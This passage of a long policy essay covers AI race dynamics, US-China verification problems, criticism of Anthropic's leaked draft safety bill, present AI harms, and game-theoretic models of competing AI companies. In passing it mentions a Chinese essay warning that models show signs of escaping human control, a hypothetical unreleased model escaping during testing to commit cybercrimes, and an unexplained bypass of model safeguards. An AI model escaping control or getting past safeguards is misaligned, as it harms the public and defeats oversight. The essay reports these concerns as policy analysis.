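Some Chinese officials appear to share that last concern. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to anything, and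 Chinese leaders could believe all of it and still race because they expect America to. But it does make it harder to assume that China would refuse to discuss a slowdown.

The two governments have also begun to cooperate in a small way. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help keep either country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

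### Checking an agreement

Neither country is likely to keep to a slowdown unless it can tell whether the other is doing the same. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise. A government could also keep its best model secret, and nobody else could then test it.

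Large data centres are easier to find, but an inspector still has to learn whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspection thorough enough to tell might expose company or military secrets, which gives both governments a reason to refuse access. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This would avoid disputes about how capable a model is, but inspectors would still have to distinguish research from other uses.

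Technical progress also makes any fixed limit outdated. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling by three quarters each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 6,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites, and a fixed limit on chips would permit more capable models every year. No government has yet shown how to solve these problems.

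### What would settle the question

Better evidence about the American lead would show how long the United States could slow down alone. The most useful comparison would include unreleased models. Governments could get information about these from evaluators inside their own countries' companies, but not easily from those inside a rival's. The November chip rule will also provide a test. If Chinese releases become less frequent over the next year, the lead depends heavily on chips, and Washington can extend it. If Chinese companies keep pace without the rented chips, a slowdown by the United States alone becomes harder to defend.

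Even a trial of inspections at a few data centres would be informative. If inspectors could reliably detect a hidden training run without learning what else the chips were doing, the strongest reason to expect cheating would disappear. Otherwise, each government would have to rely on intelligence agencies and the other's word.

About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying superintelligence by a month would allow at most about five million deaths that it could have prevented. An increase of 0.06 percentage points in the chance that AI kills everyone alive would cause as many deaths on average. If a month of extra safety research lowers that chance by more than 0.06 percentage points, the delay saves lives even if superintelligence would end all death at once. Nobody has measured how much a month of research would lower the risk, and the effect would depend on what researchers did with the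 time.

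## The case that the alarm serves the companies and hides present harms

A company that calls its own industry dangerous and asks for regulation may profit from both the warning and the rules. David Sacks, himself a technology investor, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics on the left often share his suspicion, although most of them want more regulation and he wants less. Some add that talk of catastrophe distracts from the people AI already harms.

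### What would count as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests rather than the public's. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay $10 million a year for a licence, but that cost can put a start-up out of business.

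A company can also support a rule because the rule is good, so its support proves little. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss say that anyone alleging capture should show that a policy departs from the public interest in the industry's favour, and that the industry worked for that result. They also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken the rules that bind them. Sacks worries that rules will burden newcomers too heavily, while critics on the left mostly worry that the leading companies will face too little regulation. Evidence of capture would come from whom a rule exempts, who bears its costs and what companies ask for in private.

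Sacks's version does not fit two California bills well, because both spared small companies. SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. SB 53, which became law in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

Sacks has a better case against a bill Anthropic drafted in 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the bill treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would take about seven million hours to reach that threshold. At $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But Congress could fix this by raising the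 threshold or exempting companies with little revenue, and Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

Private lobbying looks more like corrosive capture. In 2023 *TIME* obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI law, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Amodei says that Anthropic offered California a stronger draft of SB 53, and that lawmakers had to weaken it before even one other large AI company would stay neutral.

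### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own AI safety bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage.

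Independent evaluators would look for such risks and report them to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) points out that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

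After receiving a report, the department would still have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

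Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but not laws on child safety. A rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override mostly the same laws. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim concluded that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He still preferred its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

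Anthropic had a particular reason to want judges involved. Mike Masnick recounts at Techdirt that in June the Trump administration put export controls on the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after someone bypassed their safeguards, and the company shut off access to both. After that experience, Anthropic may sincerely fear arbitrary power, but it may also write a law that protects itself better than it protects anyone else.

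Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. In a defence reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that the draft turned an existing public proposal into legal language for a few congressional offices, that the risk threshold came from California law, and that a court could act quickly, as it can in workplace safety emergencies. He also promised to narrow the override of state law. Mowshowitz objected that the harm from a workplace accident is limited, while losing control of a frontier model might be permanent, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue about it afterwards.

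Amodei gave his own account in a December post on X, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) published in full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill and that the override was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the text because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. This is hard to reconcile with the company's October statement, quoted by Bot Mutiny, that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

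He still defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency that can block whatever it likes may never develop a rigorous procedure and may approve models too easily, whereas one that must justify its decisions to a judge has to be thorough. He may be right, but he named no agency that had behaved this way, and the argument doesn't explain why the judge should hear about only one side's harms. Amodei conceded that Anthropic is not free of bias.

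The draft is good evidence that a company can ask for less regulation in private than its public warnings suggest is needed. It is weaker evidence of successful regulatory capture, because Congress has not passed the draft. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that even Amodei's later and stronger proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and Anthropic's lobbying on the next bills will show whether he means it.

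### Who would pay for the proposals

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to require testing that the company already does.

Karpf's most practical objection is about the evaluators who would work inside each company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check, he argues, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people invested in the company's success. He compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He says bank supervisors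 do better because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November outline would make evaluators compulsory, which answers part of the objection but does not settle who pays them.

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would cost the companies that make them:

| Proposal | Cost to a leading company | Possible advantage to it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | High, because rivals that are behind can catch up | Small, unless rivals must wait longer |
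| Government power to block a model | Potentially months of lost sales | Public trust, if the power is used fairly |
| Evaluators inside the company | Staff time and exposure of secrets | Rivals must match what it already does |
| Federal override of state laws | Almost none | One set of rules, perhaps weaker ones |
| Export controls on chips | Low, since chip makers lose the sales | Weaker Chinese competitors |

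Capture explains the last two rows well but the first two poorly. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask the government to make it wait while others caught up. It might do so if it expected Congress to ignore the request, so its conduct on bills that could pass is better evidence of its motives.

Some critics do not want the industry to help write its own rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for thinking regulation unnecessary but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. The writer Cory Doctorow made a similar objection to rules for social media in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He argued that if governments give technology giants expensive public duties, such as policing what users post, only giants can afford to perform them, and governments become reluctant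 to break them up. An AI company that writes its own rules could become indispensable in the same way.

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wants the threat of lawsuits to discipline AI companies instead of an approval system. Karpf similarly cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable under its existing powers. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to others and gives it little chance to write the rules. But a court can act only after someone has been harmed, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Liability therefore works much better for harm from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice than for a catastrophe.

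### Whether a convenient warning can be true

The fear of losing control of machines is much older than the companies that now express it. They did not invent it to sell a product, though they may have found it useful since. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Among the people who warn of it today, Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

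AI safety researchers outside the companies are not completely independent. A few wealthy donors have paid for much of the research in the field, and its researchers often move to frontier companies. On the other side, Meta and investors such as Andreessen and Sacks stand to gain if governments leave AI unregulated.

A conflict of interest affects how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If a company would warn of the danger 90% of the time when it was real and 80% of the time when it was not, its warning should raise their estimate only to 53%. If an independent researcher would warn 90% of the time when it was real but only 30% of the time when it was not, the researcher's warning should raise the estimate to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a self-interested warning can be true and still deserve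 little weight. The case for urgency has to rest on test results and incidents that outsiders can check.

### The harms already here

Critics who call the alarm a distraction reject the usual picture of AI risk as well as the priority it gets. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together based on how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the four replied that harm comes from what people and corporations do, and that talk of powerful digital minds helps them avoid responsibility.

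They could point to many present harms. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and in 2018 reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. *TIME* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT less toxic. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

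Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise paradise from AI and people who predict doom both make it sound far more powerful than it is. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that exaggerates a technology's power "criti-hype". Warning that a product might end the world encourages investors to think it extraordinary and employers to think it can replace a clerk. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, calls artificial general intelligence "the argument to end all arguments", because such a large promise or threat makes low wages and polluted neighbourhoods seem minor.

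The claim that language models only imitate text is now hard to defend, since imitation alone would not have produced Anthropic's new attack on encryption. The warning about Claude Mythos was also more than advertising, because the model had found real flaws. Masnick, who thinks the truth lies between hype and proper caution, reported at Techdirt that people in the industry found the model good and useful but "not magical". The critics are still right that a company is answerable for what its system does to a job applicant or a teenager, however clever the system is.

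### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its benefits, or described its immediate effects on society, such as bias. They then said how much various risks concerned them.

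Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harm. Participants were generally much more concerned about immediate harm to begin with. With a sample this large, a strong distracting effect would probably have shown up.

But participants in the experiments could rate two risks as high without choosing between them, while institutions have limited time and money. A legislative committee with ten hearings a year has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage on what journalists and officials consider important.

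Evidence about governments is mixed. More than 100 civil society groups and individuals complained in 2023 that Britain's summit on AI safety had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Yet California passed SB 53 on catastrophic risk in the same session as a law to protect children from companion chatbots. None of this shows what legislators would have done without the talk of extinction. A better test would be to track hearings, staff and research grants over several years to see whether work on present harms shrank where attention to catastrophe grew.

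## Whether competition makes companies take more risk: models and an experiment

A company can fear AI and still rush because it expects its rivals not to wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma behind premise 2 of the argument for urgency, and it applies only if racing is each company's best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists have tried to work out when that is true. They write down what each company can choose and what it stands to gain or lose, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. Such a model can show what would have to be true for companies to race and what might make them stop, but it can't prove that real companies do race.

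### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

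A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more, and more precautions when *μ* is large, because skill then decides the race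 and cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

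Adding teams usually raises the danger, but lowers it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For example, with *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's positions. If everyone can see that two teams are close, the leader has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and *e* is 1, its safety level falls to 0.1 and its chance of causing a disaster is 90%.

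The teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, so none of them can see a rival speed up and then respond. In a race where teams can respond, knowledge can have the opposite effect, so this result does not necessarily count against the openness that advocates of pacing want.

Rendall and colleagues add that even if every team tries to be responsible, teams will disagree about what is safe. The most optimistic one is then likely to go first, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer organisations can train frontier models, but the problem can arise with only two that disagree.

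### When two companies would rather pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which covers alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the level that safety has reached, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

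A company with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate *e*^(*αA* − *βB*), where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. The other symbols are as follows, with invented values for an example in which time runs in years:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Speed at which safety advances | 0.5 |
| *α* | Rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits | 0.10 |
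| *β* | Rate at which its rival's progress lowers them | 0.06 |
| *r* | Discount rate, by which a company values later profits less | 0.05 |
| *λ* | Hazard rate once capability has passed safety | 0.01 or 0.03 |

The hazard rate can also grow as capability moves further ahead of safety, but the calculation is simplest when it stays constant.

Suppose the companies start level with each other and with safety. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, or 4% a year, for as long as they survive. Each company is then worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) times its current yearly profit. If both pace, moving at speed *g* so that they never pass safety, profits grow by only 2% a year but there is no risk. Each is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

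*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the growth companies give up by pacing, which is 0.02 in the example. If the hazard rate is 0.01, racing is worth 50 years of current profit and pacing only 33.3. If it is 0.03, racing is worth 25 and pacing is still worth 33.3. Two companies that cared only about profit would therefore prefer to pace together once the yearly risk passed about 2%. Below that they would prefer to race, even if the disaster would kill people who had no share in the profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they counted those deaths too.

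The formula compares joint outcomes, in which both companies race or both pace, and neither company can choose for the other. The same profit rule gives the value of each combination when the hazard rate is 0.03 and neither company ever reacts to the other:

| | Rival races | Rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 25 | 100 |
| Company paces | 11.1 | 33.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but real rivals react to each other. If the rival starts racing as soon as the company does, racing is worth 25 instead of 100, which is less than the 33.3 from continuing to pace. Two companies can therefore keep each other to a slow pace without government intervention, provided that each expects the other to notice and respond.

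Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on the hazard rate:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.02 in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because either company would gain by breaking away.
- Between 0.02 and (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.05, both are equilibria, so each company does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 0.05, pacing is an equilibrium but racing in all circumstances is not. A company in the lead would gain by slowing down alone for a while, since only the leader's model creates the danger and the safe period is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up.

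Premise 2 is therefore too simple. In the middle range, a company that slows down alone gains nothing if its rival is determined to race, but the two could keep to an agreement to slow down. Faster safety research would make such an agreement easier to keep. If safety advanced at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the threshold at which pacing becomes worthwhile would fall from 0.02 to 0.01, because companies would give up less growth by pacing.

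Pausing is harder once capability has passed safety, because the existing models remain dangerous during the pause until safety catches up. With a hazard rate of 0.03, the formulas imply that two evenly matched companies would pause if safety could catch up within about 6.4 years, but would rather keep racing if it would take longer.

### Hidden models and trust

Companies often have models that nobody outside has seen, as Anthropic did when Claude Mythos was finding security flaws. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A company can then race in secret while its rival paces. By the time the rival finds out and responds, the company has a lead it can keep.

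In the example with a hazard rate of 0.03, pacing survives if the lag is shorter than about 11.8 years. With a rate of 0.022, just above the threshold, the limit is 2.2 years. Both limits are long because the example's invented profits change slowly. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, which may be more realistic for AI companies, the limits would fall to about 14 months and less than 3 months. Pacing survives a lag of any length only if the hazard rate is above the upper cutoff.

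This is a strong argument for the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an outside group that tracks unreleased models, such as METR, shortens the lag and so makes cheating less attractive. But Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which may make the openness that could end the race harder to achieve.

Company heads have described the same problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), starts from this exchange. It models two companies that can each permanently stop development, and assumes that the danger comes from developing more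 advanced AI, not from using existing AI. If both stop, they keep their profits and the risk ends.

Suppose another month of development would raise all of a company's later profits by 3%. If the month carries a 2% chance of disaster, the company will continue even if its rival has stopped. If the chance is 4%, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because otherwise the risk remains and the company falls behind.

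When each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, they never go past the point at which stopping together becomes worthwhile, because one stops knowing the other will see this and follow. Competition still takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further. This assumes that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a company gets from its own progress.

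If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on how strongly each company suspects that the other would never stop, whatever happened. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but if it is weak, two companies that would both like to stop almost always do.

When trust is moderate, better monitoring can make matters worse. A company that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof, so each may wait for the other to stop first. Even faster monitoring solves this problem, and so would a rule that made both stop on the same day, if each believed the other would obey.

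### Three companies and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of three companies racing through a critical period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. More capability research shortens the period, which leaves less time to learn how to make the final, most dangerous models safe.

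The companies get through the period in 18 months when they race. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months. This table compares these results with some cases in between:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
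| Race with no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These results follow from chosen assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of competition to produce that share. The calculation can show how much of such a race each incentive would explain and how much different remedies would help, but not whether companies race, because it assumes they do.

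One incentive to hurry is the prize for arriving first. Gan assumes that a year's head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize, relative to that rival, by 2.5. Some company wins the prize however fast the industry moves, so a rule that applies to every company removes this reason to hurry without eliminating the prize.

The other incentive is an externality. A catastrophe caused by any one company would wipe out all three, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the industry's total. Gan leaves out the loss to everyone else, so even the common rule protects only the companies' interests.

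The two incentives differ in how much safer an extra month must make the whole period before a company will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the month must lower the total hazard over the period by at least 0.25 percentage points. The externality raises this threshold to 0.75 points, and the prize raises it to about 8.3. A company in the race will therefore refuse many delays that all three companies would welcome if they decided together.

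In Gan's model, removing the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is most of the reduction the common rule achieves. Keeping the prize but making each company count the full hazard from its own research lowers the chance to 33%. How much of the common rule's effect is credited to the prize depends on which change is made first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the prize accounts for 44%, so the externality (the hazard companies don't count) matters more.

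The distinction affects which policies would work. Liability for accidents makes a company count more of the harm it causes but does not remove the prize. In Gan's model, sharing discoveries would slow companies down. If they all published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also considers only the danger of misalignment, so it leaves out the risk that criminals could use an openly published AI system.

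### Why one company's restraint achieves little

If only one of the three companies in Gan's model follows the common rule, it cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power. Its rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if all three companies followed it.

The main reason is that the careful company controls only a third of the danger. If its rivals had not slowed at all, the chance of catastrophe would still have been about 61%. By Gan's formulas, the careful company would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%. Although everyone would be safer, the company would be roughly a fifth worse off than if it had raced. For the same reason, a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace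 would not last.

More modest restraint by one company does only slightly better relative to what all three could achieve together. If one company cuts its research share from 50% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did so. That is still a large reduction in the risk to everyone else, and a company that cared about those people might think the sacrifice worthwhile. The calculation shows that restraint by one company can help but is a poor substitute for a common rule.

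Spending more on safety does not stop the race either. If all three companies raised the share for safety research from 5% to 25%, they would feel safe enough to put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 53.6%, or to 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September, which covers safety controls but does not limit speed.

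More competitors would make the race faster and riskier. Going from two companies to four would shorten it from 27.7 months to 14.6 and raise the risk from 53% to 81%. This agrees with most of what Armstrong and his co-authors found. Merging companies would slow the race, but it would also concentrate power.

The exact figures are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no strength of competition makes companies choose the 50% share that Gan assumed. The machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed gave median answers of 5% or 10% to a different but related question, so many of them might reject the chance of catastrophe that the model assumes. In that case, this version of the model would no longer fit, but companies could still have reason to race.

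### An experiment with paid players

The theories assume that companies calculate their interests perfectly, which people seldom do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company developing a technology. They analysed data from 338 participants. The game resembles a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful developers pay more and move more slowly, but only careless ones risk an accident.

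In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency; if the players tied, each got 50. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development.

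Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and players in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about equally often.

The rules may partly explain this. Even in the 90% group, a player who made one unsafe choice in nine rounds had only a 10% chance of a setback. Against a rival who always played safe, one unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. Making one unsafe choice was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always playing safe. The high maximum risk therefore did little to discourage an occasional unsafe choice.

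The more interesting results are patterns the researchers looked for afterwards. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

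The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. These patterns are all associations, since each choice also depended on what had happened earlier in the game.

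The experiment provides little evidence about whether competition itself makes people less careful, because nobody played without a rival. A careless winner also risked only their own score, whereas a careless frontier company could harm its rivals and the public. The players were individuals playing for small sums, while a company has a board, investors, customers and lawyers, some of whom push for speed and some for caution.

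The tendency to answer a rival's risky move with another risky move carries over best from the experiment to real companies. It does not depend much on the game's exact numbers, and economists have seen similar behaviour in many experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas. If company heads react in the same way, one careless release could make the next more likely. A visible act of caution might also spread, as supporters of pacing hope.

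### When competition rewards care

Companies also compete to make products that work. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. Hallucinations put off customers, especially in fields such as finance where mistakes are expensive, so a company that got rid of them would gain a large advantage. In some economic models, rivals can spend too much on the safety of their products because each is trying to take the other's customers.

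This is a good objection to the claim that competition always reduces safety. It holds when customers can see failures, suffer from them and switch to another company. Buyers learn quickly which chatbot writes faulty code, but they can hardly tell which company is less likely to cause a catastrophe that has never happened. A company that spends more on preventing one may see no visible benefit for years, while its rival has a better product to sell now.

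The victims of a disaster may not be customers. Trout's example, written before the Hugging Face break-in, was an unreleased model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. Since the model was not yet on sale, buyers could not have avoided the harm by choosing another. Competition can thus make AI more reliable in everyday use while leaving its rarest and worst failures neglected. Trout recommends compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning does not depend on insurance being the right remedy.

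Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study that Trout cites found that companies in industries with fewer competitors invested more in pollution control, but a later study contradicted it. Other studies found that firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. This suggests that financial pressure may matter more than the number of rivals, which is a reason for concern about AI companies that spend more than they earn.

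Rivals can also have a common interest in preventing accidents. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American plant owners realised that an accident at one company could ruin the reputation of all. They founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and share good practice, and its findings now affect what owners pay for insurance. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself. But the institute had the backing of a government regulator that could revoke the owners' licences. The owners also acted only after a serious accident, and an industry can learn this way only if people can recover from its first one.

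### Data that would test the models

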